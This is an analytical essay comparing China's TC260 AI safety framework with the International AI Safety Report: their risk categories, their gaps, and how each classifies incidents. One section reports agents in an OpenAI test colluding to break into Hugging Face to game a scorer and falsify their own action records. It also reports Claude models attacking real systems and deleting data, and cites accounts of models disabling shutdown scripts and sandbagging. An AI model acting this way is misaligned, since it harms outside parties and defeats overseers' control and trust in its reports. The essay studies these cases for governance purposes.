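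Company policies followed local law closely. Of the nine companies, only DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese, had rules on disrupting social order, and each covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's generative AI measures. Zeng and colleagues warn that wide coverage does not necessarily mean a good policy, since avoiding some of the risks Chinese regulators list amounts to censorship.

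Apparent agreement also depends on the level of detail. Every company's policy mentioned harassment, but the category contains 11 specific risks, and no single policy named more than six. Similarly, the Framework and the Report both cover crime but name mostly different crimes. The total of 314 risks also depends on how the researchers drafted the list. They produced 132 of the risks, or 42%, by combining each type of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, and each type of discrimination with each protected characteristic.

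Counts like these also go out of date as governments revise their documents. In June 2024, harm to workers appeared only in the American executive order, and no company's policy covered it. Fifteen months later, Framework 2.0 included a warning about labour.

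## How does each scheme classify AI agents that break into real systems?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Because nobody had ordered the attack, it was a malfunction under the 2026 Report's definitions, and more likely a reliability failure than a loss of control. In Framework 3.0, it fits in at least three places: model behaviour that departs from expectations, agent risks, and autonomous cyberattack. TC260 could have taken the break-in into account, since it published 3.0 two months afterward, while the Report came out five months before the break-in.

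### What the agents did

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and the records of their actions and reasoning. The agents were attempting a cybersecurity benchmark in which each had to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

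Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Some joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts investigators checked contained small successful falsifications.

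The investigators had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication, though METR says no important removals went unmarked. The counts of messages and participants are probably accurate to within a small margin. The findings about motive are less certain because they depend on what the agents wrote while reasoning.

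Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents of its own. In each, the prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the real internet.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
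- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then realised that its surroundings were real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic had found the first three by July in a review of 141,006 test runs. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Unlike the OpenAI agents, the Claude models worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done.

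Other developers had similar cases. *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (曹, 2026) reports that a Meta model altered a company's internal systems during a test. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded unauthorised behaviour in ten of 122 tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a finding by the US firm Frontier Security that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment.

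### The Report's answer: a malfunction, but which one?

The Hugging Face break-in was not malicious use under the Report's definition, which requires an intention to cause harm. OpenAI's testers asked the agents to attack software, but only practice targets, and they meant no harm to Hugging Face. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London, whom 曹 quotes, argues that the real problem was OpenAI's failure to control its test, but even if he is right, carelessness does not amount to an intention to cause harm.

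This classification is awkward for a reader who looks up the case under cyberattacks, because the Report covers cyberattacks under malicious use. The gap hardly mattered in February, when the Report identified no fully autonomous attack.

Intent is also hard to judge from outside. Shao Pengming, who heads an institute for technology strategy and security at Shenzhen Technology University, told Cao that investigators can usually infer a human attacker's intent from the attacker's behaviour, but struggle to tell an accident from sabotage when an AI system acts without explicit instructions. Shao fears that governments could misread such an intrusion and end up in a confrontation. Hugging Face's engineers could reasonably have treated the attack as malicious use when it began on 11 July, before METR published its findings on 26 August.

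The Report divides malfunctions into reliability failures and loss of control. The Opus 4.7 case fits fairly easily under reliability failures, although its consequences were unusually serious. The model misjudged the limits of its task. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

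Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. The company withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers had restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

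The change of diagnosis affects the classification, because a model fooled by a badly configured test is unreliable, while one that continues despite signs of real harm shows something closer to the tendency to undermine control, one of the Report's three conditions for loss of control. The tendency was narrow, however, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise.

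The Report's definition of loss of control also requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, and none of these cases clearly meets that condition. The Claude runs each ended after 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the OpenAI case, many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and activity on their message board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. METR does not know why so many runs ended together, so the timing does not prove that anyone stopped them on purpose. Its investigation did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which might be harder to classify.

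Other definitions set a lower bar. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe a range of concerns from present-day risks to existential ones, including both AI that quickly copies itself out of its developer's reach and a gradual loss of human power. For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), researchers reviewed 130 works and found that some definitions include failures already occurring in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced AI. They propose three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how difficult it is to interrupt:

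| Degree | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Human extinction |

On the known facts, the AI agent break-ins of summer 2026 were deviations, which are less severe than bounded loss of control. The Report's definition of loss of control begins somewhere in the bounded range, so under the Report the break-ins remain reliability failures. They are also evidence about how loss of control might begin.

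### Framework 3.0's answer: several headings and two text boxes

Version 3.0 of China's framework lists behaviour that departs from expectations as an inherent risk. This includes models that break rules to complete a task. Such models may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. Most of this list applies to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

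A text box below the entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after being told to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or disguised their actions. In the last example, models trying to raise their scores exploited weaknesses in a test environment, left it and entered real systems. TC260 names no company, but that description closely fits the Hugging Face case.

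China's framework lists autonomous cyberattacks under application risks. It describes agents with a legitimate task that go beyond the rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack by themselves, in serious cases causing large incidents without warning. The accompanying box says developers now give agents access to networks, programs and files. If the limits on the model, the isolation of its environment and the live monitoring are all too weak, faulty reasoning can lead directly to actions on real systems.

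TC260 refers to the agent's own intention, whereas only a person's intent counts in the Report. TC260 can therefore call the same event an attack even if no person intended it. But TC260 attributes application risks to some kind of misuse, and an autonomous attack may not involve anyone misusing the system. The entry therefore fits its heading, the impact on cybersecurity, better than it fits the application risks group.

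Different parts of the incidents also match other entries:

| Part of the incidents | Entry in 3.0 | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules to pass a test, and falsifying records | Behaviour that departs from expectations | Inherent |
| A wrongly configured test environment | Component risks, which include poor configuration | Inherent |
| Access to systems that nobody had authorised | Agents: identity and permissions | Application |
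| Treating a real company as part of the exercise | Agents: reasoning and planning | Application |
| An attack that nobody had ordered | Autonomous cyberattack | Application |

The agent entries fit the Claude incidents better than the OpenAI one. All four describe weaknesses of a single agent, and none mentions agents that conspire. TC260 discusses unplanned group behaviour under embodied AI, with examples that include warehouses and fleets of driverless machines. Coordination was central to the Hugging Face attack. METR found that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The Report's passage on failures among several agents fits this attack better.

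The gap may come from how TC260 first approached the subject, because a list built from one agent's capabilities can easily miss what many agents do together. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes an earlier 90-page TC260 report that sorts agent risks by four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and action. Planning and memory reappear in 3.0's agent entries, and its heading on embodied AI begins with perception.

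Not all Chinese experts sort agent risks as TC260 does. Hu Xia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, speaking at a computing conference, divided them into inherent risks, such as hallucination and opacity, and derivative risks, in which people use agents for attacks or abuse them in high-risk fields (李, 2026, *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*). TC260 would call Hu's second group application risks. An attack that an agent starts unprompted fits neither of Hu's groups neatly.

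### Loss of control in three editions of the Framework

Loss of control began as a remote possibility in the Framework and now has several places in it:

| Edition | Place | What TC260 describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Real-world risks | Operators who can no longer steer a particular system |
| 1.0 | Ethical risks, last entry | AI that becomes uncontrollable "in the future" |
| 2.0 | Fifth principle | Preventing loss of control as a general aim |
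| 2.0 | Derivative risks | Escape from human control, perhaps after a sudden leap in intelligence |
| 3.0 | Fifth principle | Agents whose behaviour escapes control, as a prominent risk |
| 3.0 | Inherent risks | Models that refuse instructions or acquire access without permission |
| 3.0 | Application risks, embodied AI | One machine out of control that disrupts a whole group |
| 3.0 | Application risks, cybersecurity | Agents that launch attacks unprompted |
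| 3.0 | Derivative risks | Possible escape from human control |

In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 still describes AI escaping human control as something that may happen, but its entries on model behaviour and cyberattacks include boxed accounts of reported events.

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), makes this spread easier to understand. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In general usage, it found, the word can mean that a thing stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The fifth principle in 3.0 uses *shikong* in the first sense, for agents' behaviour. The Report's definition of loss of control covers only the second sense,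 escape from human control. A Chinese official could therefore call the Hugging Face attack *shikong* while Bengio and colleagues declined to call it loss of control, even if they agreed on every fact.

The fifth principle also has political backing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a US research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes a 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Xi listed laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the means, and TC260 lists the same four in the same order. The principle is therefore good evidence that loss of control matters to China's leadership, but weak evidence that the committee based its wording on the summer's incidents.

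### Which answer is more useful?

Classifying the break-ins under several headings is useful for preventing another incident, because they had several causes. A developer can train a model to stop when it is unclear whether a target is real. The company running a test can check its configuration and narrow the agent's permissions, and other companies can watch their networks for attacks. Yu Rui, a researcher at China's Ministry of Public Security, says in 李's article that agents cannot bear legal responsibility, which must fall on the people, organisations and platforms behind them. A scheme with an entry for each cause makes it easier to see who should have acted.

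If companies reported incidents under 3.0's headings, one might file a break-in as a model fault and another might file a similar one as a cyberattack. A regulator who counted only one heading would miss the rest. The fifth principle gives the subject a common name but doesn't provide a category for recording cases.

The Report's single entry on loss of control keeps attention on that danger and brings together theory, experiments and disagreement among experts. But its definition sets a high threshold, so an attack by 700 agents goes under reliability, beside legal briefs that cite invented court decisions. Events that might warn of a loss of control could end up in a long list of ordinary errors.

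Bengio and colleagues could avoid this without changing their definition. They already discuss laboratory experiments under loss of control, although nobody lost control in them, and they could treat the summer's break-ins the same way, as evidence about the tendencies and opportunities that loss of control would require. The UN's scientific panel on AI has made the OpenAI case a subject of its first thematic brief, according to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026).

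A scale like Apollo's would also help both schemes, but it would need finer divisions at the lower end. Xu Ke of Tsinghua University described a student who asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw in an isolated environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and erased all the data. On Apollo's scale, that accident and the attack on Hugging Face are both deviations.

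## Which risks fall between the two schemes?

AI agents fit awkwardly into both schemes, but each has a category that can include them. Other risks appear in only one list. Political content, changes in social customs, and the loss of chips to other states' export controls are the Framework entries furthest from anything in the Report. The Report's clearest addition is the harm that fake intimate images do to the people shown in them. State surveillance, concentration of power, military use and competition between developers get little coverage in either list. Many other subjects that seem to be missing from one list are covered there within a broader entry or under another name.

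### Chinese entries without a clear counterpart

**Illegal and political content.** In 1.0, TC260's entry on content covers illegal output and threats to "ideological security", which it does not define. In 3.0, TC260 also mentions illegal output under inherent risks, saying it could result from improper training data or an injection attack. Sheehan and Singer describe the Chinese Communist Party's focus on content risks as "unwavering" and count control of the information environment among its concerns about AI.

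The Report covers particular kinds of illegal content, such as fraud and sexual images of children, but has no general category for illegal content. An article praising a banned political party may be a crime in one country and ordinary journalism in another, so a report written for many governments could not classify it the same way for all of them. The Report's other headings cover the content that most countries prohibit, but they leave out political content that only some countries ban, although an organised campaign to spread such content would fall under influence and manipulation.

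The Framework's entry on the traditional social order has a counterpart in the Report, except for the part on customs, such as views of childbirth. Version 3.0 of the Framework keeps the wider concern, since TC260 includes effects on culture in its description of derivative risks.

TC260 does not explain what harm follows from a change in customs. Companion chatbots might lead some adults to put off marriage, while AI tutors might lead some couples to have more children by making them easier to raise. The wording of Framework 1.0 covers both because both would change traditional views of childbirth, but few people would call both harmful. The Report would cover users' dependence on the chatbots under human autonomy, but it has no category for the change in marriage customs.

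The phrase "social order" can mislead here. Zeng and colleagues found a category on disrupting social order only in the Chinese rules, but that category covered what people do with AI. The Framework's entry covers changes caused by the spread of the technology, even if nobody misuses it.

The risk of export controls cutting off supplies is the clearest case of a Chinese entry with no counterpart in the International AI Safety Report. In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 says that the AI industry relies on a highly globalised supply chain, and that "certain countries may use unilateral coercive measures" such as technology barriers and export restrictions. The result could be a shortage of chips, software and tools. In version 3.0, TC260 keeps the entry, refers to technological monopolies as well as export controls, and adds services to the supplies at risk. It does not specify which services,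 but they could include computing power rented from foreign data centres or access to foreign models.

Most entries in both lists describe harm that AI may do to people, but the Framework's supply chain risk is that governments may cut off the AI industry's access to chips. Each of the Report's categories starts from an AI system that somebody misuses, that fails, or that many people adopt, so none of them covers this risk.

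TC260 also calls the disruption malicious. Governments that restrict chip exports usually say they do so to keep advanced computing away from rival armed forces, so they would call the same act a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues avoid recommending policies, and they could hardly adopt the Chinese entry without judging whose policy is right.

TC260 objects to export controls that other states impose unilaterally, not to export controls in general. In Framework 1.0, it asks companies that supply models and algorithms abroad to comply with export control requirements.

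The technical measure in Framework 1.0 is a poor match for this risk. TC260 asks developers to consider the security of their chip, software and data supplies, and to find and fix flaws quickly. That would help a company with a defective component, but not one whose supplier had stopped selling. A company could prepare by holding spare parts or using several suppliers, but neither would replace a chip that only one country's firms can make.

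The dispute over trade policy also obscures a safety problem. A hospital might read its scans with an AI service that runs on imported processors. If the exporting country bans the sale of spare parts, patients may wait longer for a diagnosis, or the hospital may keep using equipment that it cannot repair. The 2025 Report's section on single points of failure covered a related danger, a fault in a system that many organisations share. The 2026 edition drops this heading on dependence, and the Report has a gap on export controls.

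**Embodied AI.** The gap here is mostly that the International AI Safety Report has no heading for these risks. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework has four entries on them. A blocked view, a sudden change of light or a faked signal may cause a machine to misread its surroundings. A wrong decision or broken hardware may injure someone or damage a production line. Where robots provide care or company, people may mistake a humanlike machine for a person, a robot may violate someone's bodily boundaries, and responsibility for an accident may be unclear. The last entry covers groups of machines, where one machine's fault can spread to the others.

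The Report's scope includes models that control robots, so its list covers most of these cases. A robot arm that hits a worker because its model misread a camera image is a reliability failure. If criminals use AI to break into a fleet of delivery robots, that is a cyberattack. The list does not cover two parts of the Chinese entries: mechanical faults such as a worn brake, which have no connection to AI, and unclear responsibility, which is a weakness of the law.

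TC260 had a practical reason to give embodied AI a separate heading. In March 2026, six months before version 3.0, its secretariat and a working group on new technologies published a study of safety standards for embodied AI in industry, with support from the China Electronics Standardization Institute and other bodies. A committee that prepares standards for factory robots can use a list of robot risks. Such a list is less useful to reviewers of scientific evidence, because many studies of unreliable models apply whether the model controls a robot arm or answers questions.

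TC260 names self-awareness in its entries on escape from human control in both 1.0 and 2.0. In 2.0, as Jiang quotes it, TC260 wrote that such a development "cannot be excluded". The rest of those entries corresponds to loss of control in the Report. Loss of control does not depend on awareness, since a system could copy itself and resist shutdown without being aware of anything.

Self-awareness can mean consciousness, where a system has experiences of its own, or only that a model has accurate information about itself, such as the fact that it is an AI taking a test. Researchers can test for the second. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 mentions models that recognised a test but does not call them self-aware.

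The countermeasures in 2.0 work whether or not "self-awareness" means consciousness. According to Sheehan and Singer, they include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and they call for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop a conscious system as well as an unconscious one. The Report's omission of self-awareness therefore makes little difference to how people keep control, though it would matter to anyone asking how people should treat a conscious machine.

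### Entries that the Framework treats faintly

Among the subjects in the two editions of the Report, the Framework covers copyright and the decline of critical thinking but only touches on non-consensual intimate images and market concentration.

The Report lists intimate images among the criminal uses of AI-generated content. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the Report's finding that accessible tools "have substantially lowered the barrier" to making harmful fakes. Many of these tools are free or cheap, require no expertise and let users stay anonymous.

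None of the 26 entries in Framework 1.0 mentions intimate images. The fakes it describes mislead people, defeat identity checks or spread propaganda. According to Jiang, Framework 2.0 calls for deepfake detection in settings such as government information disclosure and the collection of evidence for courts. In all these cases the danger is that somebody will believe the fake. The entries on models, data, agents and robots in Framework 3.0 do not mention intimate images either.

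A fake intimate image can do harm even if nobody believes it. A teacher whose pupils pass one around may suffer as much even if everyone at the school knows it is fake. Labels and detection software, which help against fraud, would do little for that teacher. Preventing the harm requires image tools that block such requests, or platforms that remove the pictures quickly.

Version 1.0 of the Framework still covers sexual images made without the subject's consent, because its entry on content includes privacy leaks, infringement and illegal output, and pornography is illegal in China. A Chinese regulator would therefore not need a new category to act. The gap still matters to victims, because a rule against illegal material also applies to a picture of an invented person, whereas the Report focuses on whether a real person consented.

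Market concentration gets even less coverage. Version 1.0 has no entry on a few companies dominating AI. Version 2.0 describes capital, technology and data gaining importance while labour loses value, but that passage is about the value of work and would apply however many AI companies there were. In the supply-chain entry of 3.0, TC260 uses "monopoly" for technology that other countries control. The closest technical entry, on flaws that pass from one model to others, covers the danger of building everything on the same model, but leaves out high prices, the exclusion of competitors and the political influence of large companies. The Report currently offers little more, because it dropped its heading on the subject in 2026.

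Copyright appears in several entries of version 1.0 of the Framework. TC260 mentions infringing material in training data and in AI output, and asks developers to prevent both. It also warns that a company's algorithms may be stolen, so an AI company may be the infringer or the victim. Version 3.0 also touches on copyright in its entry on training data of unclear origin.

The Report's concern about declining critical thinking closely resembles a warning in 2.0, noted by Sheehan and Singer, about independent learning and creative ability. TC260 also added a countermeasure in 2.0, where the guidelines for users warn against overusing AI, according to Geopolitechs. The Report's wording is broader. Both documents cover a student who lets a chatbot write every essay, but an accountant who stops checking the software's sums clearly fits the Report's description of excessive trust and only loosely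 fits the Chinese wording.

### What the Report dropped and TC260 kept

Some gaps opened only in February 2026, when the Report narrowed its scope and dropped headings that matched entries in China's Framework. The table shows where the main subjects stood before and after.

| Subject | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Malfunctions | No heading | Several entries in 1.0; an algorithm risk in 3.0 |
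| AI divide | Systemic risks, for research and development | No heading, but figures on use | "Intelligence divide" in 1.0; uneven development, as a cybersecurity problem, in 3.0 |
| Energy, land and water | Systemic risks, under the environment | No heading | Absent from 1.0, added in 2.0 |
| Privacy | Systemic risks | No heading | Data risks in 1.0 and 3.0 |
| Copyright | Systemic risks | No heading | Named in 1.0; lawful data sources in 3.0 |

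The documents mean different things by an AI divide. The 2025 Report dealt with who develops AI, while the figures that remain in the 2026 edition concern who uses it. Bengio and colleagues report that 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but that the share of the population using them varies enormously between countries. In 1.0, TC260 wrote only that the divide among regions would widen, without saying whether it meant regions of China or of the world. In 3.0, TC260 gives the divide a new meaning by linking it to cybersecurity. It says that uneven development of AI is upsetting the balance of cybersecurity capabilities, so the danger to those who lag behind includes attacks they cannot repel.

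TC260 added the use of electricity, land and water to its list of risks in September 2025, and the Report dropped its environmental heading five months later. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* names the environment among the subjects of the 2026 edition, but none of that edition's eight sub-categories is environmental.

Leaving a subject to other assessments is reasonable if they cover it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a common list for people who audit AI systems, provides a partial check. It compares eight categories of risk with a range of frameworks, including those of TC260, the OECD and the US standards institute NIST. Coverage is broadest for bias and fairness, privacy and confidentiality, and security and misuse. Environmental impact is covered less widely, mostly in frameworks that deal explicitly with sustainability.

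On this evidence, readers of the 2026 Report can more easily find guidance elsewhere on bias and privacy than on energy and water. But the comparison can overstate coverage, because it marks a framework as covering a whole category if it matches a single subcategory. It also counts mentions in governance frameworks, which cannot replace a review of the science. A company may read in ten documents that it should avoid bias without learning which methods work.

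### An outside list: the MIT AI Risk Repository

Combining the two lists would close many of the gaps above. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends treating existing schemes, including Framework 3.0 and the MIT AI Risk Repository, as complementary because they identify risks along different dimensions. Combining the lists works for robots and copyright, where one list supplies what the other lacks. It does not help with subjects that both lists cover thinly, and finding those subjects requires a third list.

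The Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain, is a convenient one. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks that the researchers extracted from 74 existing frameworks and classifications. They sort the risks in two ways. One classification records how, when and why a risk occurs, including whether anybody intended it. The other divides the risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are:

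- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems

Researchers built the Repository from earlier lists, so it cannot reveal a risk that all of those lists missed. Its subdomains also don't measure how likely or serious a risk is. The Repository is useful here because its compilers had no reason to favour either the Chinese scheme or the Report's.

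The table takes six subdomains from the list that MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) published with the Repository. The Chinese column covers version 1.0 of the Framework and the known additions in 2.0. The entries on models, data, agents and robots in 3.0 do not fill these gaps.

| MIT subdomain | Framework | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Covers disinformation and the profiling of people; does not name surveillance by states | Covers influence; no entry on surveillance |
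| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Covers cyberattacks and weapons in the hands of non-experts; no entry on armed forces | Covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; no entry on military use |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Covers the falling value of labour; no entry on concentrated power | Covers effects on workers; no entry on concentrated power |
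| Competitive dynamics | No entry | No entry |
| Governance failure | No entry | No entry |
| AI welfare and rights | No entry | No entry |

The Chinese framework comes closer to covering state surveillance than its headings suggest. The entry in version 1.0 on sorting people into groups and treating some of them worse could apply to a state. TC260's countermeasures include strict limits on systems that work out a user's identity, preferences and "personal mindset" from the user's questions.

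This wording neither names governments nor exempts them. A shop that charges more in poor districts and a police force that singles out a religious minority would both fit the entry. But the harm it describes is discrimination, so a government that watched everyone equally closely would fall outside it. The limits on profiling concern people's questions to AI systems and would not obviously apply to street cameras.

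The 2025 Report discussed the use of AI to infer sensitive facts under the heading of privacy, which the 2026 edition dropped. In the 2026 edition, state surveillance might fit only under malicious use. That category requires an intention to cause harm, and officials who used AI to track critics would probably say they intended to keep order. Both lists therefore leave a gap around state surveillance, and it is larger in the 2026 Report.

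Concentration of power falls between the two schemes because both treat human control as the safe condition without specifying which humans should have it. A very capable system that always obeyed one company's directors or one ruler would be under control and working as its user intended. Sheehan and Singer touch on the problem when they write of Chinese fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The Report's closest passage covers secret tampering with powerful models, so it would not apply to a group that held power openly.

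Other documents also neglect power centralization. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how well the documents in AGORA, a collection of AI governance texts, covered each of the Repository's subdomains. Power centralization was among the five subdomains that the fewest documents covered, along with environmental harm, AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, and economic and cultural devaluation. A language model can misread a document, but it would have to repeat an error across much of the collection to change this result substantially.

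**Military use.** Both lists cover the risk of weapons reaching people who should not have them. TC260 is worried about non-experts designing or acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and in 1.0 it asks for better tracing of the end uses of AI systems to prevent uses such as making these weapons. The Report's studies of biological risk measure how much AI helps people with laboratory tasks. An army that uses AI to choose targets for its drones already has the skill and the legal authority, so neither concern applies. Such a system may also work exactly as its commander wishes, and people on opposite sides of the war could disagree about whether its use is malicious.

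Competition between developers makes other risks more likely without being a harm in itself. Two companies that each want to release a model first may both cut their testing short, even though each would prefer to test longer if the other did the same. Version 1.0 of the Framework lists technical conditions that raise risk, such as poor explainability, but no conditions within the industry. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped the interim version's separate group of risk factors, where competition could have been listed.

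In the preface to 3.0, TC260 expresses concern about speed, but it attributes the acceleration to AI that improves itself and does not mention rivalry between companies or states. TC260 is unlikely to have left this out because it was unaware of the argument. In the television interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, which the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 reposted, the presenter mentioned that the head of a US technology company had recently called on developers to slow the training of large models.

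The remaining subdomains are less troubling. Governance failure is missing from both lists, probably because both documents exist to prevent it, and the MIT Initiative found that most governance documents cover it. Both lists cover multi-agent risks better than most documents in AGORA do. The Report has a passage on failures among several agents, and TC260's 3.0 has an entry on groups of robots. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* found strong coverage of agents only in frameworks written for them, but its comparison appeared in July 2026, two months before TC260 published 3.0, which has headings and an appendix on agents.

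AI welfare is a strange omission on the Chinese side. TC260 lists the possibility that AI may become self-aware, but considers only what such a system might do to people. If a system were conscious, people might also be able to mistreat it. Uncertainty about whether this can happen, which many researchers would point to, doesn't explain the omission, because both versions of the framework (1.0 and 2.0) include self-awareness despite the same uncertainty.

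### Why the gaps exist

Scope best explains what the 2026 Report leaves out, because the report states its limits and the reasons for them. Scope accounts for the omission of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It is a weaker explanation for the omission of concentrated power, which many people worry about because they expect AI to become extremely capable. A review of risks at the frontier of AI could have included it. Scope explains even less about the Framework's omissions. TC260 did not limit version 1.0 to the most capable systems, yet that edition has no entry on intimate images or market concentration.

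The purpose of each document explains more of the Chinese omissions. TC260 pairs its risks with measures that developers, operators and users can take. A cybersecurity standards committee cannot write the competition law needed to address market concentration, or the limits on police needed to address state surveillance. Military use is also outside the normal work of a civilian internet regulator. However, TC260 lists several risks that no technical measure can remove, such as challenges to traditional views of childbirth and other countries' export controls.

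The Report's purpose is to review evidence, which helps to explain why it does not cover changing customs, for which there is no agreed harm to measure, or self-awareness, for which there is no agreed test. However, Bengio and colleagues included loss of control even though their evidence for it consists of theory and laboratory experiments, so they must also have considered how severe the outcome could be.

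Authorship might matter because people tend to notice the dangers that affect them. Alibaba and Huawei, which appear in the acknowledgements of 2.0, need advanced chips, and any entry on market concentration would be about companies like them. But in the same edition, TC260 warns about open-source models, which, as Sheehan and Singer note, Chinese developers have released in large numbers and the government has generally supported. This counts against the theory, because companies shaping the list to suit themselves would have had good reason to tone that warning down.

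*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, concludes from the comparison by Zeng and colleagues that governments see AI risks through their national priorities and so regulate differently. This explanation fits ideological security and export controls well. A document's scope and purpose would not lead a technical committee to describe another state's trade policy as malicious.

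Chinese politics does not easily explain the Framework's warning of a marked decline in demand for traditional labour. According to Sheehan and Singer, the Chinese government wants AI to upgrade the whole economy, so it had little to gain from publishing that warning. Chinese politics also cannot explain why the Report, which independent experts wrote, has no entry on state surveillance or military use.

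Governments may also have influenced the Report. Nominees of 29 countries reviewed it, and some of those countries may not want it to discuss their own police or armies. But Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content, and an omission does not show that anyone asked for it. The 2025 edition discussed the use of AI to infer sensitive facts about people, a subject that cautious writers could have avoided. That heading later disappeared along with bias, copyright and the environment, which looks much more like a decision about scope than a concession to governments.

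## What does the difference change in emphasis and in practice?

The Framework recommends precautions and the Report presents evidence, but neither is binding. Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public, it has to satisfy the national standard on generative AI services, which has its own list of 31 risks, most of them about the content a chatbot produces.

### How the Framework turns a risk into a duty

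Both documents cover the misuse of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with peaceful and military uses, so this risk illustrates how each one works. TC260's Framework 1.0 ends with a table that links every risk to technical measures and broader governance measures. For dual-use technology, which includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the table lists two technical measures. The first is to limit a service to what the user's situation requires and remove features that people might abuse. The second is to trace the end use of AI systems to prevent their use in making weapons of mass destruction.

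TC260 also asks developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training data. This measure fits the weapons risk most closely, but the table links it to poisoned training data and data leaks, so a safety officer who looked up weapons there would miss it. Sheehan and Singer, writing about 2.0, treat this exclusion as a countermeasure to the weapons risk, which is plainly its purpose.

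The table's governance column is less precise. It attaches the same five measures, including training AI safety specialists and international cooperation, to all 13 application risks. Of these measures, tiered management matters most for weapons. Under it, TC260 wants tighter control of end use and a register of AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", which Version 1.0 does not set.

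None of the four sets of guidelines in Framework 1.0 mentions weapons, so a reader has to infer who is responsible from more general duties. A person who wants to make nerve gas with a chatbot's help counts as a general user, and the guidelines for general users cover choosing reputable products, protecting personal information and avoiding addiction. The relevant duties fall on service providers, which TC260 asks to publish prohibited uses, monitor risks in real time, reserve the right to end a service when they detect misuse, and report safety incidents to the authorities.

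| Measure in 1.0 | Who would have to act | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weapons data out of training | Model developer | A system that looks up outside documents may find the data anyway |
| Limit services and remove features open to abuse | Service provider | Someone who runs a downloaded model has no service provider |
| Trace end use | Service provider, government | A student and a poisoner may ask the same question |
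| Register systems above a threshold | Developer, government | No figure for the threshold |
| End the service and report the incident | Service provider | The provider has to notice the misuse first |

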